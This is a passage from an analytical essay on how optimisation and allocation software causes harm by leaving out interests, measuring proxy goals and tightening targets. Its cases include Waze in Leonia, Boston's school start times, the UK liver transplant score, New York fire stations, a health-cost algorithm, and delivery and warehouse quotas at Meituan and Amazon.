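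Leonia first tried closing its streets to non-local traffic, but this turned out to be illegal. The paper proposes slowing some of the streets instead, for example with speed bumps, lower limits or traffic lights. Choosing which ones is another optimisation problem:

minimise the total length of the altered streets

subject to every route across town taking at least as long as the highway

The residents cannot add a term to Waze's objective, but they can slow traffic on their streets, which raises the travel times the app already counts. In a computer model of Leonia with 661 street segments, the app starts to divert drivers when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. If the town could slow each street by up to 25 per cent, diversion would start at 26 miles an hour, and with slowing of up to 75 per cent it would start at 19. In the model of Lieusaint, a larger French town, slowing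 of up to 75 per cent lowers the threshold from 16 miles an hour to about 10. No town had tried slowing its streets in this way.

The defence also slows the residents' own journeys and might move some of the traffic to the next town. The drivers have a case too, because saving ten seconds each is a real benefit, the roads are public, and people in Leonia presumably drive through other towns. Some through-traffic might well be justified if somebody weighed the two sides. The app's rule is objectionable because it gives the residents' interests no weight, so it produces the same route whether the harm to them is trivial or serious.

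### Boston's school start times

The reply that people can correct an objective seems much more plausible for Boston's public schools. The district served the families, officials had consulted them, and they could vote against the politicians in charge. The district had 125 schools and spent more than a tenth of its billion-dollar budget on transport. Because each bus served several schools in turn, the schools started at staggered times, mostly around 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30.

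In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's competition for a better way to plan the routes. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, report that their software needed 530 buses, while the manual plan had used 650. The district cautiously removed 50 in the first year and saved almost 5 million dollars. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The model limited walking distance and riding time, so the software could not save a bus by making children walk farther or ride longer than the district allowed.

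The team then turned to the start times. Their model has a penalty for each school at each possible time, based on how undesirable that time is, and a penalty for each pair of schools, which is high when the same buses can't easily serve both. The software gives every school one time and looks for the smallest weighted sum of these penalties. After consulting families, the district had settled on four main aims, which it planned to pursue equitably. It wanted more high schools to start after 8:00, because early starts deprive teenagers of sleep, and fewer elementary schools to finish after 4:00. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and to spend the savings on transport in classrooms.

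It did very well by these measures. It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. The modellers estimated the savings at up to 18 million dollars, while the law professor Ellen Goodman puts them at up to 15 million in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019).

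The plan also changed the start time of 84 per cent of the schools. At 17 elementary schools the change was two hours or more, according to figures from a city councillor's office in *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Some moved from 9:30 to 7:15. None of the four aims was to limit disruption. But in their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues explain that a modeller can limit it by adding a penalty for every start time that differs from a school's current one, and they list this among the options they explored with the district.

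If the objective includes a penalty m for changing a school's start time, a school moves only when the change improves the rest of the objective by more than m. If m is zero, any improvement is enough, and a two-hour shift counts no more than a ten-minute one. One would expect a plan that moves 84 per cent of schools when m is zero or very small.

Parents described harms that the objective had left out. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) quotes a mother at a school committee meeting who spoke of "elementary school children at the bus stop at 6:30 in the morning". Earlier starts also meant earlier finishes, before 2:00 at some schools, so families needed more hours of paid childcare. One parent calculated that after-school care for two children already cost over 700 dollars a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.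 Parents with children in different schools faced several timetables. Other families were pleased. In WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times parents push back* (2017), a mother of three said she looked forward to having her children home earlier.

The superintendent defended the plan as racially fair. Before it, 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have started that early, which would have closed the gap but made very early starts more common in all three groups. Results across all ages were better because high-school students gained so much. The Regulatory Review reports that about 54 per cent of each major group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular time, an improvement for all of them. Comparing racial groups could not reveal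 that part of this improvement depended on earlier starts for young children. Kulynych and colleagues similarly argue that software can distribute unsafe housing and bad jobs perfectly fairly and still harm everyone who gets them.

The modellers replied that the old times were also unfair, since elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later. They argued that no timetable could please everyone, because parents disagreed even within a single school, and each extra point of satisfaction in the district's survey could require dozens more buses. They also showed critics a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all were white, in a school system where about 15 per cent of families were white, according to Joi Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. Ito, an MIT professor who had publicly criticised the plan, came to think it was better for most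 people. K-12 Dive reports that Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the team, said "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture" when he and his two colleagues became finalists for the 2019 Franz Edelman Award, an operations-research prize.

Much of this is persuasive, and it shows that the old timetable was not a neutral baseline. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan. It argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, and so would find it hardest to adjust. The objective also did not count a family's ability to rearrange its day. The modellers called the families' concerns legitimate and said that the model could include them. Ito adds that the modellers could have ruled out some of the most unpopular results, such as dismissal at 1:30.

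The school committee approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and by 22 December the district had decided not to introduce the new times. It kept the bus routes but abandoned the new start times altogether, rather than revising the objective and running the software again. As a result, high-school students did not get their later mornings and classrooms did not get the money. There were less drastic options. Michelle Wu, the council president, had said that no school should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. Adding that limit as a constraint would have spread a two-hour change over two years.

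Even a revised objective would have depended on which families the district heard from. Families at schools with many disadvantaged pupils were less likely to answer its survey, and few of them seem to have protested. If officials had set the new weights by the number of complaints, the families who already had the best start times would probably have gained the most.

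## Harm from measuring the wrong goal

Besides leaving interests out, an allocation system can measure the wrong goal. The people who run it can seldom observe their real goal when they make a decision, so they optimise a measurable substitute, known as a proxy measure. A courier firm that wants satisfied customers might count parcels per hour, and a university that wants able students might count exam marks.

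Every proxy misses something, and often this does no harm. In the rehabilitation programme with one free place, Q scored 8 points of expected benefit and P scored 5, so Q got the place. Suppose that the score misses 4 points of real benefit for each of them. The true figures are then 12 and 9, and Q is still the right choice. But if it misses 4 points for P and none for Q, P's true benefit is 9 against Q's 8, and the programme has treated the wrong patient. Write m for a person's measured score and e for the part of the real benefit that the measure misses. Q outranks P on the measure, although P should come first, when

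e(P) − e(Q) > m(Q) − m(P) > 0

A measurement error that falls mainly on one kind of applicant can reverse a ranking that a larger error, equal for everyone, would leave unchanged. The error recurs every time such a person applies, even if the system's aim is good and its arithmetic is correct.

### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Around 70 patients a year die on the UK's liver transplant waiting list, according to *The perfused liver utilisation study (PLUS)*. Until 2018, transplant centres were offered livers by region and chose among their own patients according to need. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ allocation, set up a working group to recommend the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it.

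No method of ranking patients for a liver transplant is best at everything. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three methods that the health service considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, though they may not live as long after the operation. Ranking by utility favours the patients who would live longest with the new liver, which leaves the sickest more likely to die waiting. Ranking by benefit compares each patient's prospects with and without a transplant, and favours those who would die soon without one but live a long time with it.

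The working group recommended the benefit approach in November 2014. The scheme's developers simulated all three approaches on past patients whose data they had not used to build their statistical models. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the benefit approach performed best overall on deaths and years of life.

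The National Liver Offering Scheme began on 20 March 2018. When a liver becomes available, software gives each eligible patient a Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

It counts both terms over the next five years only. The expected number of days is the sum of the patient's probabilities of being alive on each day of that period. The maximum is 1,826 days, for a patient certain to survive all five years. The calculation uses 16 characteristics of the patient, including age, blood tests and tumour size, and 6 of the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

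Some livers are allocated differently. Patients in immediate danger come before everyone else. If a donor's heart had stopped, a nearby transplant centre gets the liver and chooses the recipient itself. The software randomly sets aside about one in ten of the remaining livers for people with less common conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time.

### Why five years matters

NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The scheme's score uses a five-year count as a proxy for those years of life. According to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the developers chose five years because follow-up data for that period were readily available and longer records were not. If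 one patient would gain 8 years from a transplant and another 35, the score counts at most 5 for either.

In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group told the health service that the cap underestimated what younger patients would gain. It also objected that young adults would have to compete directly with all other adults, whereas children had priority for small livers, and that the model ignored how years of waiting affect a career or a family. Narayanan and colleagues found no clear reason why the developers had not addressed the problem, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how large it was. In 2024 the developers still listed the cap among the scheme's limitations without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

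By then researchers had measured that effect. They took age and blood-test results from 1,808 patients assessed at the transplant unit in Edinburgh, filled in the other inputs with representative synthetic data, and calculated what the scheme would predict for each patient. The two age groups were equally ill by the standard British measure of liver disease, the UKELD score, with a median of 56 in both. The predictions were very different:

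| Median prediction | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(Subtracting the first row from the second gives 1,336 and 712. These differ slightly from the bottom row because a difference between medians is not the median difference.)

The older group's lead is therefore 1,336 − 712, or 624 days. Survival without a transplant accounts for 598 days and survival with one for 26. Most transplant patients live for nearly the whole five years, whatever their age, so the "with" term is near its maximum for almost everybody and hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the scheme mostly ranks patients by need, although its supporters had presented predicting survival after surgery as the main reason to adopt it.

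How much longer would younger patients have to live for the order to reverse? Suppose that 85 per cent of transplant patients in both age groups are alive after five years, which is roughly the overall average. Suppose also that the yearly risk of dying without a transplant stays constant. On the median figures, about 17 per cent of the younger patients would then get through five years without a new liver. Their later survival adds some 180 days to the group's average, and these count against transplanting them. The two groups draw level when

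0.85 × (extra days lived by a younger survivor) = 624 + 180

which gives about 946 days, or 2.6 years. A 40-year-old who has already lived five years with a new liver would probably outlive a 65-year-old in the same position by more than that. Counted over a lifetime, then, the younger patient would probably come first.

*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares transplanted and untransplanted patients over a much longer period. It puts the average gain at 4.93 years for ages 18 to 29, 6.43 for 30 to 49, 6.30 for 50 to 69, and 3.67 for 70 and over. The longer period clearly lowers the oldest patients' ranking, but it barely separates a 40-year-old from a 60-year-old and puts the youngest adults below both. These averages still count survival only up to a fixed time limit, which leaves out the most for the youngest, and people who received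 livers may have differed in other ways from those who did not. The cap can therefore reverse the order of two patients, but removing it wouldn't necessarily help every young adult.

The existing order is also defensible if older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, because putting them first then helps reduce deaths on the list. When the scheme began, the share of livers going to older patients rose, and death rates evened out across the age range. A system that counted whole lifetimes might leave a 65-year-old with little chance of a liver, which many people would also consider unfair.

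That defence depends on the 263 days being about right, which is open to doubt. Nobody can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the transplant, so the models have to estimate it from patients who stayed on the waiting list. When the researchers ran the same patients through the allocation systems used in the United States and by Eurotransplant, which covers several other European countries, neither system gave such priority to age. Under the British scheme, some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while their disease was too mild, as measured by UKELD, to meet the minimum for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high.

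### An error over cancer

The scheme also had a fault that cannot be defended as a choice of goal. The developers had fitted one set of formulas to patients with liver cancer and another to patients without it, because the data came from two sources. As a result, the software predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, and gave the patient with cancer a lower score. Narayanan and colleagues report that patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic.

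About a fifth of the adults who joined the non-emergency list in the first year had this kind of cancer, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Neither set of formulas looked wrong alone, so the fault showed up only when someone put the same patient through both. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022. In April 2025, a group of patient charities was still asking in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) whether the change had worked.

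The test used earlier for Australia's Robodebt scheme separates the two problems. Applying the stated rule properly to the true figures would have removed the cancer fault, because cancer does not make an untreated patient live longer. It would not have removed the effect of the cap, because even a perfect forecast of the next five years leaves out what happens after them.

### Lives saved and younger patients' chances

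The scheme seems to have done considerable good, at least at first. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years and that patients lived longer from the date they joined. Survival after transplants did not get worse. Later results are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant reported in October 2025 that the figure had since ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year patients joined.

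These results come from comparing one period with another, and the time studied includes a pandemic. The scheme also introduced the score at the same time as it replaced regional allocation with a national list. Narayanan and colleagues suspect the benefits came from measuring need better, from reaching very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers, or both. If so, the health service could have had most of the gain without the five-year measure of benefit.

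The dispute became public in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she discovered by accident that a score would decide her place, found that her liver doctors knew little about it, and learned that neither a doctor's judgement nor an appeal could change it. She worked out how the score treated younger people by trying a calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had put online. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill".

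NHS Blood and Transplant replied that such claims were wrong and could frighten patients unduly. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they had the highest score in the country, and another 285 in that age group had received one by other routes. Trivedi was therefore wrong to say "impossible", but these figures don't establish whether younger patients have a fair chance, because that depends on how many of them were waiting and how ill they were. The 133 come to about 44 a year, while hospitals have transplanted roughly 320 livers a year through the score over the scheme's life.

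PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. Its September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, called the livers that centres allocate themselves a "lifeline", since doctors can use them for patients whom the national score ranks low. These patients may wait years. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and by the second could do little except sleep on the sofa. The score values a day like that the same as a day in good health, so it gives low priority to patients who are miserable but unlikely to die soon.

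### The 2025 review

A committee under Douglas Thorburn, a liver specialist who co-wrote the developers' 2024 paper, reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's response sets out the committee's main recommendations. The new system should score patients by need, taking into account quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the risk of death. The score should not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and there should be a tool for calculating it. The committee also wanted a simpler system that could be updated quickly when the evidence changed.

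Ranking by need would drop the attempt to measure benefit, which had made little difference to the order anyway. But it would not automatically help younger patients. If "need" meant the scheme's present forecast of survival without a transplant, a typical older patient would still come first, with a forecast of 263 days against 861 for a typical younger patient. The recommendation on age could change this. The two age groups in Edinburgh were level on the UKELD measure, which uses blood tests and leaves out age.

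The charities had earlier asked for a different remedy, a score that gave more weight to years beyond the fifth. This is more feasible than when the scheme began because longer records now exist. But the two remedies conflict, and choosing between them requires deciding what the scheme is for. Counting more years favours younger patients, while an age-neutral measure of need gives a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same illness the same priority.

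The appeal would also be new. The existing National Appeals Panel considers people who fall outside the standard criteria for joining the list, as Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*. It does not hear complaints from people already on the list about ranking too low.

At the start of 2026, the review's recommendations were still being prepared for implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, with age among its inputs. In November, statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). Manas (2025) then announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a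 co-author of the Edinburgh modelling, would lead the implementation. PSC Support had reason to worry about the pace, since the health service had still not made some changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier.

### Fire engines in New York

In the late 1960s, New York's Fire Department could choose where to station its fire companies (each an engine or a ladder truck with its crew), but it had no reliable way to work out how much damage or how many deaths an extra minute's delay would cause. The New York City-RAND Institute, which the city founded with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for military analysis, built models to help. The models used travel distance and travel time in place of fire damage.

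Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, gave a simple rule. If a district of area A has n companies ready to respond, the average distance from a fire to the nearest one is about

D = k × √(A / n)

where k depends on the street pattern and on how evenly the companies are spaced. The square root appears because each company covers an area of A / n, and the distance across a patch of ground grows with the square root of its area. Cutting four companies to three multiplies the distance by √(4/3), an increase of about 15 per cent. That sounds tolerable for a quarter of the cost.

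But it assumes that every company is in its firehouse. If an average of b companies are out at other fires, the number ready to respond is n − b. Suppose that each of the four companies is busy half the time, so that two are free on average. Closing one does not reduce the number of fires. If the total time spent on them stays the same, an average of two of the remaining three companies are busy and only one is free. The distance is multiplied by √(2/1), a rise of about 41 per cent. The real increase could well be larger, because at times no company is free, and a fire that burns longer before anyone arrives takes longer to put out.

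However, travel time changes by a smaller percentage than distance. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner (1975), in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances in New York City*, found that time on short runs grows with the square root of distance, because an engine that is still accelerating covers the last stretch fastest. A short run that becomes 41 per cent longer therefore takes about 19 per cent more time.

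Whether a model accounts for busy fire companies can decide which district loses one. For example, a crowded district of one square mile might have four companies, and an outlying district of four square miles might have one. Moving a company from the crowded district to the outlying one shortens long runs by a lot and lengthens short ones by a little. If companies are always free, the move reduces the total distance travelled to fires unless the crowded district has at least 7.6 times as many fires. If the crowded district's companies are busy half the time, that threshold falls to twice as many. The mathematics to account for this was available, because Kolesar and Blum's law allowed for busy companies.

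Even a correct figure for total travel distance counts a mile to a fire in a detached house the same as a mile to a fire in a crowded tenement. Poor districts full of old buildings had many fire companies close together because they had many fires. On a map of travel distances, these districts looked well supplied.

In November 1972 the city disbanded six companies and moved seven others, drawing on the institute's analysis. The city closed more as its finances collapsed over the following years. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace (1998), in *A Plague on Your Houses*, argue that the cuts fell on poor, crowded neighbourhoods and let fires spread from building to building. They also blame the resulting loss of housing and displacement of families for some of the later spread of tuberculosis and AIDS. Joe Flood (2010), in *The Fires*, reports that seven census tracts in the Bronx lost more than 97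 per cent of their buildings to fire and abandonment between 1970 and 1980. He criticises the models, but also describes officials who spared firehouses in neighbourhoods with political influence.

The modellers had a serious defence for using travel time as their measure. *Fire Department Deployment Analysis* (Walker, Chaiken and Ignall, 1979), the project's own account, explains that nobody had a sound way of converting response time into lives or property saved. Travel time was measurable, and arriving sooner is never worse. The modellers meant their calculations to inform fire chiefs, who knew the buildings and could overrule the results. Without a model, a city short of money might have closed just as many fire companies with less idea of the consequences.

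Fires had also been increasing for years before the 1972 closures. Landlords were abandoning buildings, and some were burning them for the insurance. Removing busy companies probably made some fires worse. But it is easier to show that the proxy was flawed than that it caused the devastation of the Bronx, which had too many causes for anyone to say how much the closures added.

### Spending in place of illness

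The liver score left out part of the benefit to younger patients, and travel distance left out part of the harm to crowded districts. In American healthcare, researchers were able to check a proxy against what it stood for, patient by patient. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the cost-predicting health-risk algorithm mentioned earlier, which hospitals and insurers used to find patients for extra care programmes.

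At the hospital studied, a score in the top 3 per cent led to automatic enrolment. The software did not use race as an input, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But at the enrolment threshold, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. This was because the health system spent around 1,800 dollars a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less access to care, and the software counted their lower spending as better health. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

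The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. The change required no new data about race and no more sophisticated method. This suggests that the spending target had stayed in use mainly because insurers already held the figures and nobody had compared them with patients' health.

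Soon after the study appeared, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, asking it to correct the problem or stop using the software. In 2024 the federal government adopted a broader rule against discrimination through tools that guide patient care. By May 2025, covered healthcare providers had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Narayanan and colleagues, writing about the liver scheme, warn against relying on lists of inputs, because what a system predicts often matters more. The spending algorithm did not use race as an input, so a hospital that checked only for race would have missed the problem.

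## Harm from targets that tighten as people meet them

Many organisations set targets based on what people achieved last time. This can produce a tightening target, where meeting one target leads managers or software to set a harder one. Whoever sets targets this way may only want an accurate estimate of how long the work takes.

Suppose the courier firm allows 60 minutes for a delivery and fines anyone who is late. The couriers hurry, and on average they finish 5 per cent early, in 57 minutes. The software records 57 minutes as the normal time and makes it the new limit. The couriers again finish 5 per cent early, in about 54 minutes, which becomes the limit after that. After n rounds the limit in minutes is

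T(n) = 60 × 0.95^n

The target falls to 51 minutes after three rounds, 44 after six and 38 after nine. By then the couriers have to work almost 60 per cent faster than at the start, though nobody at the firm chose a 38-minute target.

This can happen even if couriers are only trying to be on time. Lifts, red lights and slow kitchens make delivery times vary, so under a 60-minute limit, a courier who averages 60 minutes is late about half the time. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the firm tolerates lateness on 3 per cent of orders, a courier has to average about 50.6 minutes. If the firm then resets the limit to that average, it removes the margin that kept couriers punctual, and they have to hurry again to create a new one.

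A slower average would in principle lengthen the limit, but a courier who slows down alone has little effect and is still fined. In a fleet of 100, one person who takes 10 minutes longer raises the average by six seconds. Economists call this kind of tightening the ratchet effect. They first studied it in Soviet factories, where managers who beat their plan got a harder one the next year and so learned to hold back output. A manager could do that alone because the plan was based on that one factory's results, whereas couriers would have to slow down together to lengthen the limit noticeably.

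The average can also rise when slower workers leave. Couriers A, B and C deliver 12, 10 and 6 parcels an hour, an average of 9.3. If the firm drops C, the average becomes 11, and B falls below it without slowing down.

The software records how long a delivery took, but not how the courier managed it. Suppose the limit is 38 minutes and a lawful ride takes exactly that long. Half the couriers save 5 minutes by riding the wrong way down a street, so the average falls to 35.5 minutes. Once that becomes the limit, everyone who obeys the law is late. The limit keeps falling until couriers cannot go any faster or somebody sets a minimum time.

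### Food delivery in China

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation of the food delivery business, available in English as Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020). Meituan and Ele.me dominated the market. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told the reporters that the platform had announced shorter time limits three times between 2016 and 2019. The longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018, coincidentally the same fall as in the nine-round example. In October 2019 an Ele.me rider in Beijing noticed that his shortest limit for 2 kilometres had dropped from 32 minutes to 30.

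Gig riders lost half their fee if they were even a minute late. Full-time riders belonged to a station, which usually had to keep late orders below 3 per cent. If it didn't, its rating could drop and its manager could lose pay. Every year, the lowest-ranked tenth of stations in each region risked elimination. Managers therefore had their own reasons to press riders for speed. One Shanghai rider said he rode against traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver.

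Some time limits were too short for reasons unrelated to past performance. A rider in Guizhou showed the reporters a screenshot of Meituan's navigation sending him nearly 2 kilometres against the traffic. A video blogger who worked as a rider for a few days found that the app gave walking directions, which ignore one-way streets, and based the time limit on them. Dantzig's diet calculation had a similar input error, which treated vinegar as containing no water. Managers also added pressure. At one station, the software stopped giving a rider new orders at 12, but in a storm the manager could exceed that limit by assigning orders by hand.

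Renwu provides strong evidence that the limits fell and that riders broke the law to meet them. Its evidence for the loop is weaker, because the reporters did not have the formula and the notices suggest that managers had a part in the reductions. Some of the time saved must also have come from better dispatching, since sending the nearest rider by the best route shortens a delivery without anyone riding faster. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that improved software let four riders handle deliveries that had needed five.

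The accident figures are also weak evidence, because they don't account for growth in the number of deliveries. In the first half of 2017, traffic police in Shanghai recorded a delivery rider killed or injured about every two days. In the first half of 2019, food and parcel couriers in the city had 325 accidents, which killed 5 people and injured 324, and riders for Ele.me and Meituan accounted for around a third each, according to Caixin Global (2020). Some of this apparent increase would have happened even if each trip had stayed as safe as before, because the business was growing fast. Meituan alone delivered 2.5 billion orders in the third quarter of 2019. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, considered the shrinking time limits the most important cause of accidents. Her view deserves weight because the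 riders described exactly how they made up the time, but nobody has published a figure for accidents per delivery that would confirm it.

Both platforms responded at once. Meituan said it would give riders eight minutes of flexibility, and would extend the limits or stop taking orders in bad weather. Ele.me let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, which critics said passed the responsibility to customers. A rider interviewed in an article from Progressive International (2020) recalled an earlier seven-minute grace period on a 30-minute limit, which still had to cover waiting for the kitchen. Extra minutes do little to stop a target from tightening. If a platform added eight minutes to a 38-minute limit once and then kept resetting it as in the courier example, the extra time would be gone after four rounds.

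The Chinese government went further in July 2021, when the market regulator and six other official bodies issued guidelines telling platforms not to assess riders by "the strictest algorithm" and to relax their time limits. That September, Meituan published an outline of how it sets those limits. Its software makes one estimate from a statistical model and three more as safeguards, then gives the rider the longest of the four. This could stop the limits from tightening as riders speed up, as long as the safeguard estimates don't also shrink.

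In November 2021, riders were still complaining to the news agency AFP about penalties for lateness and about time limits that included the restaurant's cooking time (Seow and Zhang, 2021). Meituan later promised to phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025. That would remove riders' main reason for aiming to finish well before the deadline, but those who earn a fee per order would still gain by hurrying, so recorded delivery times could keep falling. In a statement quoted in The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, Meituan also pointed to safety training, compulsory insurance, and smart scooters and headsets, which may well protect riders but do not change the time limit.

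### How Amazon sets its pace

In Amazon's warehouses the target is usually a number of items per hour. The majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, under its chairman Bernie Sanders, investigated the company for 18 months and published its findings in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024). The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. Workers reported that Amazon expected up to 450 items an hour from people picking goods out of containers that robots bring to them. At a machine that seals small packages, the figure was 600 an hour, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

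Amazon compares each worker's speed with that of others doing the same job at the same site. The slowest 5 per cent may get a warning, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though the company says this is rare. In 2020, a worker also had to be below half the expected rate to be at risk, but the Senate staff could not establish whether that condition still applied.

Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its published reply to the Senate staff, it said its expectations depend on what a site's team is accomplishing in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. Amazon therefore asks only for what "the vast majority" of its people already do. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that managers invent impossible numbers, but it also describes a target that the company recalculates from past performance.

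How fast such a target tightens depends on where the company sets it in the range of workers' speeds. If it is the average, about half the workers miss it and have to speed up. If it is a rate that 95 per cent of them reach, only the slowest have to speed up, and everyone else comes under pressure more gradually, as the slowest improve or leave. But a rule that singles out the slowest 5 per cent would still apply to someone even if everyone at the site became a fifth faster.

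In late October 2026, Li Andersson, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, led a delegation of seven members to two Amazon warehouses in Germany and one in Poland. Their report, which she presented in November, described starkly different accounts from managers and workers, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026). Workers and union leaders complained of surveillance and rising targets. The delegation saw that the work was physically demanding and that automation had intensified the pace. Andersson told the newspaper, "The faster you work, you are rewarded with having to work even faster." Her article for a general audience, *Europe vs. Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk* (Andersson, 2026), attributes this to a target calculated from averages.

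*Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?* (Andersson, 2026) reports that Amazon's managers told the delegation such complaints were a misunderstanding, saying they measured work processes and never individual employees. The Brussels Times' *US tech giant Amazon finally faces EU lawmakers over warehouse conditions* reported that the company had also rejected the claim that it monitored workers at a parliamentary hearing in January, but did not elaborate on how it used technology for its productivity targets. The denial is hard to reconcile with Amazon's reply to the Senate staff, which said that employees in its fulfilment centres can see their own performance at any time, since that requires a figure for each person. However, the company may work differently in Europe, and the delegation did not get a clear picture of how it uses the data.

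The claim that targets keep rising therefore rests mainly on workers' testimony, of which there is a fair amount. Agata Wypior, who represents Amazon workers in Poland, told an earlier hearing that targets were going up and that 44 per cent of workers gave up meal breaks to meet them (The Brussels Times' *US tech giant Amazon accused of snubbing European Parliament again*). An American worker told the Senate staff that managers "are never satisfied with any number". But nobody outside Amazon has published a series of its targets over several years. Two internal figures for picking in robotic warehouses suggest a decrease, from 282 items an hour in August 2020 to about 266 a year later, though they may not measure the same thing.

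### What Amazon's own studies found

In 2020 Amazon began Project Soteria to find out why injuries in its warehouses had dropped 40 per cent from their 2019 level. In March, at the start of the pandemic, it had paused warnings for slowness, stopped monitoring work rates and given staff unlimited unpaid time off. The project team examined 42 possible factors, using 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees, and concluded that the pause in warnings had reduced injuries. They also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off made an average full-time worker 15 per cent less likely to report an injury. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, which the team put down to stress and fear of dismissal.

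The Senate HELP Committee's staff recount what happened next. The team asked to keep the pause while they studied it further. Senior leaders refused, and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without harming productivity or delivery times. When warnings resumed in October 2020, Amazon gave them to the slowest 3 per cent, but it later went back to 5. (What the company's knowledge implies for blame is a separate question.)

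The team's August 2020 report then treated safety as a problem in optimisation:

maximise the rate of work

subject to an injury likelihood below a set threshold

For pickers in robotic warehouses, the plan set a rate of 341 items an hour instead of 282. To keep injuries from rising, Amazon would have needed to make seven other changes, including full staffing, much more unpaid time off and many more warnings. The Senate staff saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan. The formulation still matters because the best plan tends to go right up to the threshold, as it did with courier A's 8 hours, so any improvement in safety makes room for a faster rate.

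A trial in Washington state had more encouraging results. From April to June 2021, one warehouse moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal disorders, which include injuries to muscles, tendons and joints, fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. As with Gap's schedules, a change that protected workers may have cost the company little or nothing. However, the trial covered only one site for three months. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some job rotation, but the Senate staff could not connect this to the trial.

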